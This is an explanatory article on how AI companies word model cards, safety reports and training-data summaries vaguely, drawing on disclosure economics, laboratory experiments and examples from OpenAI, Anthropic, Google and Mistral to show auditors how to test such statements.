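# Strategic ambiguity in AI company disclosures and how to detect it

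## What AI companies publish, and what counts as a vague statement

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models publish documents that describe what a model is for, which data the company used to build it, how it scored on tests, and what dangers the company looked for before release. Any such document or public statement is a disclosure. Customers read disclosures to decide whether a model suits their purpose. Regulators, journalists and outside researchers read them to judge how carefully a company has worked, and they often have little other evidence because the company keeps the data and most of the test results private.

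A disclosure can be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers unable to tell what the company did. Such wording is strategic ambiguity when it serves the writer's interest and the writer could have been more specific. It helps to know what kind of document a sentence appears in before judging whether it meets this definition.

### The documents

The best-known format is the model card, a structured account of a model's purpose, training, performance and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers write a card of one or two pages for each trained model and release the two together. They were responding to problems discovered only after products were in use, such as commercial face-recognition systems making more errors on darker-skinned women. They wanted each card to give separate test results for each group of people,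 and for combinations such as age and sex together. They hoped the cards' readers would range from engineers choosing between models to people affected by a model's decisions.

They also built two allowances into the format. For training data, they note that the detail "may not be possible to provide in practice" and ask only for a minimum in that case. Developers also don't have to reveal proprietary techniques when describing how they built the model. A company can therefore cite the format and keep its data and methods private without breaking the rules. The format still spread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, found in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that cards from companies citing the same paper by Mitchell and colleagues varied widely in breadth and depth.

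Dataset documentation covers the material a model learns from. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups, from why someone created the dataset to who will maintain it. The questions include whether the data is a sample and of what, who collected it and for what pay, and whether the people in it consented. The dataset's creators are meant to read all the questions before they collect any data and answer them as the work goes on, mainly for people thinking of using the data. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no. They add that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. The same is true of every document described here, because each is the developer's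 own account.

Companies rarely release a model to the public on its own. A chatbot combines one or more models with filters, usage rules and an interface, and a system card covers that whole product and its safety tests. Meta argued for such cards in 2022, using the example that an image classifier can be part of a system that flags harmful posts or one that recommends posts to users, a difference that a card for the classifier alone would not show. Developers usually publish a system card at release, and many add a long technical report. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, observed that technical reports such as those for Llama 2 and GPT-4 can run past 50 dense pages, which suits few readers other than researchers.

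Developers of the most capable models also publish safety reports, either as part of the system card or separately. A safety report gives the results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It also describes the safeguards and gives the company's reasons for releasing the model. Company staff write the report, sometimes with results from outside testers, and normally publish it on or near the day of release. Regulators and independent safety researchers read it most closely.

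A company's rules for release decisions belong in its safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards each level of risk requires. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A company writes its framework before the models it will cover and revises it from time to time. Anyone checking a release needs both the framework and the safety report, since the report gives the company's findings and the framework gives what the company had promised to do about such findings.

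The newest of these documents is the training-data summary, a public account of the data used to build a model. California and the European Union now require one. Its likely readers include authors and publishers who want to know whether a company used their work, and people worried about their personal data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) takes an early look at the statements companies issued under the California law and concludes that a company can publish one without achieving the transparency the law was intended to produce.

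These documents are not a company's full record. Winecoff and Bogen, who reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 21 studies of their use in practice, distinguish documentation from transparency because a company may write down a great deal internally and publish little of it. A gap in a disclosure is therefore weak evidence that the company lacks the information.

### Vague, ambiguous, missing and false

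Readers tend to call any unhelpful disclosure "vague", so the word covers several faults, and an auditor has to deal with each one differently. For example, a reader might want to know whether a hypothetical company's chatbot could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus.

The company might write, "We carried out extensive safety testing before release." This is a vague statement, meaning one that is true in so many situations that it does not answer the reader's question. It would be true whether three employees had typed in questions for an afternoon or a team of virologists had worked for three months, and whether the chatbot had turned out harmless or alarming.

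A company might write, "On virology questions, the model scored below expert level." This statement is ambiguous because "expert level" could mean the average score of the virologists who took the test or the score of the best one, and nothing in the text shows which is meant. If it means the best score, the model may have outscored nearly all of the virologists. Adding one word would remove the ambiguity.

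An omission occurs when a company doesn't address a question at all. For example, it might report tests for hacking and biased answers but never mention biology. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so readers will notice an omission only if they already have a list of questions.

A falsehood is a statement that is untrue on any fair reading, such as "Independent virologists tested the model" when no virologist had seen it. A false sentence can be precisely worded, so readers need evidence from outside the document to expose it.

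Real passages mix these faults. If a company reports an average score but leaves out the one category where the model did badly, its statement is true but the omission makes it misleading. Recording the statement and the omission separately is still useful, because a company can easily rebut an accusation of falsehood that turns out to be a complaint about vagueness.

### The test of compatible situations

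A reader can test whether a sentence is informative by writing down their question, listing the situations in which the sentence would be true, and checking whether the answer to the question is the same in all of them. If the answer differs, the sentence doesn't answer the question, however reassuring it sounds.

In symbols, let S be the set of situations in which the statement is true, and let Q(s) be the correct answer to the reader's question in situation s. The statement answers the question if Q(s) is the same for every s in S. If Q(s) takes several values in S, but fewer than seemed possible beforehand, the statement narrows the answer without settling it. Each reading of an ambiguous sentence has its own S and needs to be tested separately.

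The common phrase "trained on publicly available data" is a good case to practise on. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), five of six leading developers acknowledge in their privacy policies that they train on publicly available internet data. A novelist reading the phrase might want to know whether the rights holders agreed to the use and whether the company got its copies from a lawful source.

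| Where the text came from | Is the statement true? | Did the rights holders agree? | Lawful source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to view: articles on an open website, all rights reserved | Yes | No | Usually |
| Freely licensed: text whose authors permit reuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pirate library: books that someone uploaded without permission | Yes | No | No |

The answers change from row to row, so the statement settles neither question. The differences can also matter in court. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) explains that copyright law may treat public material differently when a developer got it from pirated datasets or by getting around a paywall. The pirate library is a realistic entry. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a summary of a lawsuit by authors, records that Meta trained versions of its Llama model on books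 it downloaded from "shadow libraries", which offer books for free regardless of copyright.

Judges disagree about how much it matters where training data came from. In June 2025, one federal judge in California rejected Anthropic's fair-use defence for the pirated books it had kept, finding that every legal factor went against the company, while another judge ruled for Meta. *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*, by the law firm White & Case, covers both rulings. Either way, a novelist would want to know which category of training data her work falls into.

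Companies have tried to define the phrase. *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* (Axios, 2024) reports OpenAI's explanation that it uses only material "freely and openly available on the internet" and nothing behind a password or paywall. That rules out some situations on the list, but arguably not the pirate library, since a site that requires neither a password nor payment fits the description. Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI over the use of copyrighted work, told Axios that the phrase amounts to a promise that "we have not illegally hacked into a system".

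The phrase "publicly available" is ambiguous as well as vague. Axios noted its resemblance to "public domain", so a casual reader may take "anyone can see it" to mean "anyone may use it". The phrase has another meaning in privacy law. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains that under California's consumer privacy act, information is not "publicly available" merely because it is on the internet, and biometric data that a company collected without the person's knowledge never qualifies.

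The result of the test depends on the question. If the sentence said "trained *only* on publicly available data" and a reader asked whether the company used its customers' private conversations, the answer would be no in every row, so the sentence would be informative for that reader. Without "only", the sentence doesn't answer the question, because a company that trained on both public web pages and private conversations could truthfully say that it trained on publicly available data.

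With enough imagination, an auditor can find a troublesome situation for any sentence, and a hostile auditor could pad the list of situations. The list should therefore contain only things a company in that position might realistically have done. The auditor should also set the minimum specificity, meaning the least detail that will count as an answer, before reading the document.

### What makes ambiguity strategic

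The idea that organisations might benefit from unclear wording comes from communication studies. In a 1984 article in *Communication Monographs*, Eric Eisenberg objected to the standard advice that organisations should always aim for clarity. He argued that people at work have several goals, often in conflict, and that clear wording can defeat some of them. An ambiguous goal lets people who disagree support the same words. It also makes change easier and helps people in privileged positions stay there.

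The last of these bears most directly on disclosure. In *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023) explain that an organisation can make an ambiguous assertion, leave the receiver to interpret it, and then reject any interpretation that threatens the organisation. Evans (2009), in *Eric M. Eisenberg, Strategic Ambiguities*, a review of Eisenberg's collected essays, stresses that he never wanted ambiguity to replace accurate information, though she also reports the criticism that he neglected power.

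Eisenberg located ambiguity in the relationship between a source, a message and a receiver, and argued that detailed, specific language can create it as easily as imprecise language. A very long system card may therefore leave a reader as uncertain as a short one. The test of compatible situations partly reflects his view, since it starts from a particular reader's question. Eisenberg would also have wanted to compare what the writer meant with what the reader understood, but the test can't do this because an auditor has the text and seldom has access to the writer.

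Scholars disagree about whether ambiguity must be intentional to count as strategic. *Strategic ambiguity*, a 2025 review of 22 empirical studies by Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues, reserves the term for a calculated choice, as distinct from poor communication. Eisenberg used it more loosely, allowing that ambiguity might arise by accident and prove useful afterwards.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make an argument about AI vocabulary that does not require intent. Polysemy is when one word has several related meanings, and they argue that many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday meaning at once. They call the resulting practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a technically redefined word, the audience hears the familiar sense, and the speaker can fall back on the technical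 definition if anyone objects.

"Alignment" is one example of an ambiguous term. In public debate, the word suggests that a system's conduct agrees with human values. In technical work, it usually means that developers trained the system towards a measurable stand-in for those values, such as a prediction of which answers people will prefer. On the technical reading, the sentence "we aligned the model before release" doesn't show whether the model will refuse to help with a crime. It means only that training took place, so it is true even if the training worked badly.

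LaCroix and colleagues reason from examples and do not measure how readers understand the words, so it remains unclear how many people the double meaning misleads. They grant that sciences often borrow everyday words and that "agent", another of their cases, has long been a respectable technical term. But they argue that a developer who addresses the public can foresee the misreading, and that disowning it in a footnote does not cancel the effect. Auditors may find this the most usable standard, because they can argue about foreseeability from the text and its audience without knowing what anyone was thinking.

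Intent is harder to prove. An audit can show that a passage is uninformative and that the company benefits from the vagueness, for instance because it faces copyright suits, but it can seldom show more. The passage may be vague because a lawyer was cautious, the writer was hurried or the company doesn't know the answer. NTIA complained that when every company documents its models in its own way, outsiders struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

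Drafts would show whether a statement was made vague on purpose. Cappellaro and colleagues cite a 2011 study of a merger in which early versions of an agreed principle had more detail than the final one, because the parties deliberately removed detail so that everyone could sign comfortably. People outside an AI company almost never see drafts. The closest public substitute is an older document from the same company. As NTIA pointed out, Meta gave a source-by-source breakdown of the training data for its first LLaMA model but none for Llama 2. Meta was evidently able to publish such a breakdown, but readers can't tell from the two model cards why it stopped.

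## Why a company may prefer to be vague, and what readers can infer

Meta could have had several reasons for dropping its breakdown of training data, some of which would not reflect badly on the company. Since about 1980, economists have studied a simpler version of this puzzle, asking why a seller who knows how good a product is would keep quiet when buyers can guess why sellers keep quiet. Their models help an auditor decide how suspicious to be of a vague answer.

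### What a company gains

Copyright liability is the most obvious motive for saying little about training data. A list of sources helps rights holders discover that a company used their work, and gives them evidence if they sue. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions and found training data among the topics they disclosed least. But the amount of computing power used in training was also among the least disclosed, and revealing it wouldn't expose a company to copyright claims, so copyright liability can't be the whole explanation.

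Competition better explains the secrecy about computing power, because the figure helps rivals estimate what it would cost to catch up. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, distinguish good news that discourages competitors from good news that attracts or helps them. A company gains by announcing a technical lead that competitors can't copy, but loses by revealing something they can use. This would explain why a developer advertises its benchmark scores but withholds how it achieved them.

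There is fairly good evidence from other industries that companies withhold details. Smith cites studies showing that listed companies often redact contracts they have to file, and that managers on earnings calls sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or dates. In AI, xAI has argued that California's training-data law would expose its trade secrets. Outsiders can seldom check such a claim, but they can ask whether answering a particular question would help a rival. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing from the sentence "we used no pirated books".

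To protect its reputation, a company wants to look open without giving its critics material. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) landed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a high one. This is a conjecture drawn from the scores, but it gets some support from the top of the ranking, where IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments can ask for documents before they sign.

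A company may also want the freedom to change course. Nobody can easily show that it broke a vague promise, and a specific disclosure this year creates an expectation for next year. Smith describes a 2008 model by Einhorn and Ziv in which companies that disclose once tend to continue. One reason is that the first disclosure proves the company has the information, which makes later silence look worse. A company that foresees this may prefer never to start. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left them out in 2025, and Wan and colleagues could point out the omission only because the earlier figures existed. Of the four motives, this one has the least evidence, because a wish to keep options open leaves few traces.

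### Innocent reasons

Some details would help people misuse a model. If a safety report printed the questions that got a chatbot to give useful advice about growing a virus, readers could use them to get the same advice. That is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not to withhold how many specialists took part in the testing or how long they spent on it.

Contracts can also limit what a company discloses. A publisher that licenses its archive may require the price, or even the deal itself, to stay confidential. The developer could usually still say that some of its data is licensed, and roughly what share.

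A company may also be vague because it never kept the records. A team that downloaded a collection of text years ago may not have noted where each file came from. The company could say so, but few readers could verify the claim.

Sometimes a company is vague only because it hasn't bothered to give details. The 2024 edition of the index asked developers to submit reports themselves, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Several explained that they had used no human labour to create training data, so their earlier silence on that topic had hidden nothing embarrassing.

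### Why silence should not work

Suppose a company's quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The company knows its number and can prove it at no cost. It can stay silent but cannot lie. Readers who know nothing else would value a silent company at the average, 50.

Every company above 50 then does better by publishing its number. That leaves only companies between 0 and 50 silent, so readers value a silent company at 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now publish too, and the value of a silent company falls to 12.5. This continues until only a company at 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

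Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman facing a buyer who adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The argument covers vague answers as well as silence. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can be as precise or vague as he likes, provided his report is true. If a company says its quality is "above 50", a sceptical reader takes that to mean 50, because a company at 80 would have said 80, so the company gains nothing by being vague.

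Unravelling depends on the company having the information and being able to prove it at no cost, and on readers noticing what is missing and assuming the worst. Each of these conditions can fail for AI disclosures.

### When an answer has a price

*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, traces one reason a company may withhold information to Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which disclosure has a cost. The cost could be legal work, help to competitors or exposure to lawsuits. Suppose it is 15 points on the same scale.

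Let *T* be the quality at which a company is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, and let *V* be the value readers give to silence. A company that speaks gets its true quality minus 15. At the cut-off the two options are equal:

*T* − 15 = *V*

Companies below *T* stay silent. Since quality is uniform, their average is *T*/2, and readers who reason correctly set *V* at that average:

*T* − 15 = *T*/2, so *T* = 30 and *V* = 15

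Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosing its value costs a company 15. Readers can't tell silent companies apart, so they value each one at the average for the group, which is also 15. A company worth 40 would have 25 left after disclosing, which is more than 15, so it discloses. A company worth 20 would have only 5 left, so it stays silent. Every company worth less than 30 does the same, so nearly a third of companies disclose nothing, even though readers value them correctly on average. If disclosure cost 50, no company would disclose.

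Now suppose half the readers are naive and value silence at 50, as if it carried no information. The company cares about the average opinion, so

*V* = ½ × 50 + ½ × *T*/2 = 25 + *T*/4

Putting this into the first equation gives *T* − 15 = 25 + *T*/4, so ¾*T* = 40 and *T* is about 53. More generally, if a share *n* of readers is naive and disclosure costs *c*, then *T* = (100*n* + 2*c*)/(1 + *n*).

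| Share of naive readers | Companies stay silent below | Average value readers give to silence | True average of silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Half | 53 | 38 | 27 |
| All | 65 | 50 | 32.5 |

Naive readers alone are enough to stop the unravelling. If half the readers were naive and disclosure were free, companies below 33 would still stay silent.

The model deducts the same 15 points from every company that discloses, an assumption that Smith notes is often criticized. In AI, the harm from disclosure probably depends on what a company has to reveal. A list of training sources is most dangerous to a company that used pirated books. Competitors that didn't use them risk less by publishing their lists, so silence is stronger evidence of a problem than the model implies. Trade secrets have the opposite effect, because a company with the best methods has the most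 to lose by describing them. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news provokes a harmful response from others. In some of its outcomes, companies disclose only middling news and withhold the best and the worst.

### When the company may not know

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can stay silent even when disclosure is free, provided that some companies lack the information and can't prove that they lack it. Readers then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or has no information.

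Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one company in four has no records. Those companies have an average quality of 50. Among the rest, companies below 33⅓ stay silent. They make up another quarter of all companies and average 16⅔. Half of the silent companies therefore have no records and half are withholding them, and their combined average is 33⅓. A company exactly at the cut-off is valued the same whether it discloses or stays silent, so the cut-off is stable.

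In this example, a reader who accuses a silent company of hiding something will be wrong half the time. Smith shows that the cut-off also rises with the share of companies that lack the information, so better record-keeping across an industry makes silence harder to excuse.

### When nobody can check

The models so far require statements to be true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel dropped that requirement in a 1982 paper about cheap talk, economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and nobody can verify. According to Verrecchia's summary, such statements can be partly informative if the interests of speaker and listener are not too far apart.

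Suppose a company wants readers to rate it 20 points above its true quality but no higher, because customers who expect too much will be disappointed and leave. If readers believed exact claims, a company with a true quality of 40 would claim 60, so readers would learn to ignore such claims.

A coarser message can still work. Suppose companies call themselves either "basic", meaning below 10, or "strong", meaning 10 to 100, and readers guess the midpoint of each range, 5 or 55. A company at 8 would like a rating of 28. The guess for "basic" is 23 points too low and the guess for "strong" is 27 points too high, so the company honestly says "basic". A company at 12 would like a rating of 32 and honestly says "strong". No finer set of labels would keep companies honest when they want to be overrated by 20 points, and if they wanted to be overrated by 25 points or more, no label would carry any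 information.

Phrases such as "extensive safety testing" give readers little evidence, since outsiders can rarely check them. Precise figures alone would not solve the problem, because a developer that wants to look safer than it is could misstate them. Readers have reason to believe the figures only if there is some way to check them.

The models all assume that companies care only about looking good now. Smith points out that managers volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear being sued for telling investors too late. AI developers publish unflattering test results too, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every company's disclosures are purely strategic.

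### How people read silence in the laboratory

The theory does not establish how sceptical real readers are. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game between volunteers. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then judged what it was. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

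People who read an AI model card almost never find out what the company left out, so they rarely get the feedback that can help laboratory volunteers adjust after each round.

*Complex Disclosure* (2018), by the same economists, Jin, Luca and Martin, found that feedback doesn't solve every problem. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Both were told the number at the end of each round.

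Senders used a simple report, with five numbers or fewer, less than half the time. They tended to report 8, 9 or 10 simply and to hide 1, 2 or 3 in a long sum. For numbers in between, they used the longest strings, of 15 or more, in about a third of rounds. This helped senders because receivers guessed too high for low and middle numbers, and senders kept doing it in the later rounds.

Jin and colleagues asked receivers what they believed and found that they knew senders used long sums to hide bad news, but overestimated their own ability to add them up. The later journal version of *Complex Disclosure* is more cautious and allows that some receivers may have been naive about senders' tactics. Either explanation should worry a reader who feels confident about having understood a 200-page system card.

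*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports an experiment on vagueness in Munich. The researchers assigned 158 people to be senders or receivers for 15 rounds, with a secret number from 0 to 5. In one version, played by 80 people, the sender could name any range containing the true number, so a sender with a 2 could say "between 2 and 5". In the other version, the sender had to give the exact number or say nothing.

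Senders with flexible wording mostly named a range from their true number up to 5, as the theory predicts. The correct reading of such a message is its lowest value. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, while the true number was about an eighth of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classed 57 per cent of receivers as sophisticated, so the half-naive readers of the worked example seem realistic, at least for volunteers playing for a few euros.

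Senders disclosed less often when vagueness was banned. They disclosed something in 75 per cent of rounds under the flexible rule and in 51.5 per cent under the precise one, because many who would have been vague chose silence. Naive receivers made smaller mistakes under the precise rule, but the improvement across all receivers was too small to be statistically reliable. It became reliable only when the researchers limited the analysis to the 70 per cent of rounds in which senders had played their best strategy, a restriction they adopted after seeing the data. They argue, plausibly, that companies behave more like these senders than like confused volunteers, but the case for precision is weaker than the headline finding suggests.

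### What a vague answer supports

If a company has information and could easily and safely share it, a reader may infer that the facts behind a vague answer are probably worse, on average, than those behind a precise one. The strength of the inference depends on the question. Suppose an auditor asks whether outside virologists tested a chatbot, and the safety report says "we worked with a range of external experts". The company must know the answer, and adding the word "virologists" would not help an attacker or reveal a useful secret, so the auditor can reasonably lean towards concluding that none did. If the auditor instead asked which virology problems the chatbot solved, the company would have a good reason not to answer, and its silence would support almost no conclusion.

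When a company makes a vague claim that sets a minimum, it is sensible to assume at first that the true figure is close to that minimum. Deversi and colleagues give the example of a college ranked tenth, which will call itself a "top 10" college. Similarly, if a developer reports that its model beat "more than half" of the experts, the model probably didn't beat nine in ten of them. A single precise figure should override this assumption.

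A reader cannot infer from a company's silence that the truth is the worst case. In the worked example with sceptical readers, silent companies are spread evenly between 0 and 30, and their silence does not show which of any two is better. Without evidence from outside the document, an auditor can defensibly report that the company did not answer a question it could have answered in one word, but a claim that the company concealed the answer may not hold up.

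## How statements about training data are worded

AI developers used to describe their training data in some detail. OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 had a table of five sources, with the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each and the weight of each source in training. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, had a weight of 60 per cent. But OpenAI hardly described two of the sources, collections of books it called "Books1" and "Books2". Authors who sued the company in 2023 alleged that Books2 came from shadow libraries.

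Meta's February 2023 breakdown of the training data for its first LLaMA model was more open and named a collection called Books3. A few months later, authors cited that passage in their lawsuit against the company.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long technical report that gave no details of how it had built the dataset. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons and wrote only that it had used "publicly available data (such as internet data) and data licensed from third-party providers". It was at least open about withholding the details. Developers have since used similar wording, often without admitting that they are leaving anything out.

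Spoken answers can be just as unclear. In March 2024, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, what data the company had used for Sora, its video generator. Murati said it was publicly available and licensed data. When Stern asked whether that included YouTube videos, Murati replied, "I'm actually not sure about that", and she was also unsure about Facebook and Instagram. After the interview, she confirmed that Shutterstock, a stock-image company, was one of the sources. OpenAI had already announced a partnership with Shutterstock, so she had confirmed the source least likely to cause legal trouble. She may not have known about the others, but listeners had no way to tell.

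### Six devices in current statements

*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, reprints the few lines on training data from the documents for each of three new models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral's Large 3. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted more statements in January 2026, when California's training-data law took effect. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which the company has since updated, has fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's is much longer, and Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes and criticises several of its answers.

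The table lists six devices that recur in these documents. The OpenAI examples come from its California statement, the Mistral example from Open Future and the Anthropic example from Johnston. The answers in the last column contain invented details.

| Device | Example | Question it leaves open | Wording that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category without members | OpenAI: "data that we partner with third parties to access" | Which third parties, and did they own the rights? | "We licensed archives from these six publishers, who own the rights." |
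| An open list | Mistral: "products such as Le Chat or Mistral AI Studio" | Did Mistral use conversations from its other products? | "We used conversations from Le Chat and AI Studio and from no other product." |
| "May" | OpenAI: "data that may be protected by copyright" | Did OpenAI train on protected work without permission? | "Most of the books are under copyright, and we have licences for a tenth of them." |
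| One statement for every product | OpenAI: "Our systems are developed on datasets containing trillions of tokens" | Which system used which data? | "Our chatbot models used text and images. Our video generator also used film clips." |
| No proportions or dates | Anthropic: "billions of tokens" | How much data, from where and from when? | "We used 12 trillion text tokens, four-fifths of them from web pages we collected between 2019 and 2025." |
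| A process in place of its result | OpenAI: "we take steps to reduce the amount of personal information" | How much personal information is left? | "We checked 10,000 filtered documents at random, and 40 contained a private person's address or phone number." |

Most answers in the last column are about as long as the sentences they replace, so lack of space can't explain the vagueness.

### Categories and open lists

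OpenAI used nearly the same three categories for GPT-5 as in its California statement: public information, information it gets through partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. The California statement adds synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generate. Readers can learn from these categories that OpenAI trains on some ChatGPT conversations, but, like "publicly available data", the categories don't separate licensed books from pirated ones.

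The choice of verb can make a category even wider. Google and Mistral refer to "licensed" data, which implies that somebody gave permission, although a data broker may sell a licence to material it doesn't own. OpenAI's phrase, "partner with third parties to access", implies only that OpenAI got access. The European Union's form includes a question about whether the developer has signed licensing agreements with rights holders. OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No" in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and described "broad partnerships" that "may include" access to content that is not public.

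An open list begins with a word such as "including", so finding a source it left out doesn't contradict it. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5's datasets were "diverse" and included three kinds of information would still be true if a journalist discovered that the model had also learned from private medical records. An auditor can test a list by asking what discovery would make it false.

Google's list of training data for Gemini 3 Pro has six items and separates datasets that anyone can download from pages collected by crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. But one item is "other datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", which could describe almost any data a company has.

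Companies have a legitimate reason to leave their lists of data sources open-ended. A developer that adds data every week can't easily promise that a list is complete, and a false promise could carry more legal risk than a vague sentence. The developer could still state an upper limit on the unlisted data, for example that such data makes up less than one per cent of the tokens.

### "May include"

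When a company says it "may" train on certain data, readers often can't tell which meaning it intends. The company might not know whether it does, it might do so for some models but not others, or the answer might depend on an unsettled point of law. In a privacy policy, "we may use your conversations" can also mean that the company has permission to use them, whether or not it has done so.

Statements about copyright can convey very little. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm alert, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in general terms because it is hard to verify the licensing status of third-party material. That is a good reason not to list the status of every web page, but it doesn't explain doubt about whether the data contains any protected work. New articles and photographs are copyrighted automatically, so any large collection of recent web pages will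 contain a great deal of protected material.

Anthropic wrote that its data "may include" material covered by other people's intellectual property rights, in line with "standard industry practice". Johnston calls this an understatement and argues that the company should have mentioned the pirated books that came to light in litigation. His criticism of the wording is fair, but the case for mentioning the books is less certain. The ruling against Anthropic concerned pirated copies it had kept, which does not show that it used them to train a commercial model. Anthropic could safely have answered the question about copyright with a plain "yes" whether or not it did.

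Another of Anthropic's answers gives no information. The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include aggregate consumer information, which is data about groups of customers that doesn't identify anyone. Anthropic answered that its datasets may include this "to the extent such information is present" in web content or datasets it acquired. As Johnston points out, that is trivially true of any dataset.

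Google answered the same question without using "may". According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, it wrote that some of its datasets "also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". But "and/or" merges two questions that are separate in the law.

### One statement for many products

Google's California statement covers all its generative AI services, including those in advertising, phones, search and YouTube, and the Gemini chatbot. If those products were trained on different data, a single sentence can be true of all of them only if it is vague. A company that trained one product on personal information and another without it would have to write "may include" or "some of the datasets". Covering several products in one statement can therefore make it vague even when nobody intends that.

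A merged statement is reasonable when several products run on the same model, but it becomes a problem when the products differ. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, criticised Google for issuing one European summary for a family of Gemini models. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within one family, and the review found that these often showed important differences. A company could avoid most of the duplication by publishing one shared account with a short list of what each model added.

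### Amounts and dates

None of the three passages that Open Future reprinted gives the size of any source or the period it covers, which makes it harder to judge a model's likely faults. A model that took 1 per cent of its text from medical journals and 30 per cent from discussion forums will probably handle health questions differently from one with the shares reversed, but the same list of sources would describe both.

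Vague amounts can also mislead. Anthropic's California statement gives "billions of tokens" for the data behind its Claude models. In its European summary for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion (10,000 billion) text tokens. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the summary came out half a year later and covers a newer model. But Johnston notes that Meta had used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 by 2024, so a total in the low billions was implausible for a leading model.

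A reader who assumed the true figure was close to the stated minimum would have been badly wrong here. That assumption suits claims such as test scores, where a higher number makes the company look better. A company has little reason to disclose the full size of its dataset, because revealing a larger one may only help competitors and copyright claimants. Before interpreting a vague number, an auditor should work out whether the company would prefer readers to guess too high or too low.

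Dates can be ambiguous too. OpenAI wrote in its California statement that it started collecting data in "approximately 2018" and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so "our datasets" must exclude some of the data OpenAI has trained on, and may include only the data behind products that the law covers. The European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a collection period that begins in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so the company was probably counting pages that others had gathered. "Collect" can mean copying pages or acquiring a copy that others made, and each date may be correct under one of these readings.

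Anthropic wrote in its disclosure that the collection period for public information varied by model and appeared in each model's card. Johnston did not find the period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He also found no date of first use in either document, although the law requires one. An auditor should follow every such reference and record the answer as missing if the other document doesn't contain it.

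### Steps in place of results

A company can sound careful by describing its efforts without disclosing what they achieved. OpenAI's statement that "we take steps to reduce the amount of personal information" would be true whether a filter had removed nearly all the phone numbers in the data or only a few.

A company can also state its intention instead of an amount. On its help page *How do you use personal data in model training?*, Anthropic writes, "We do not actively set out to use personal data to train our models." It concedes in the next sentence that a large amount of data on the internet relates to people. That admission makes the disclosure more forthcoming, but readers still don't learn how much personal data went into the model.

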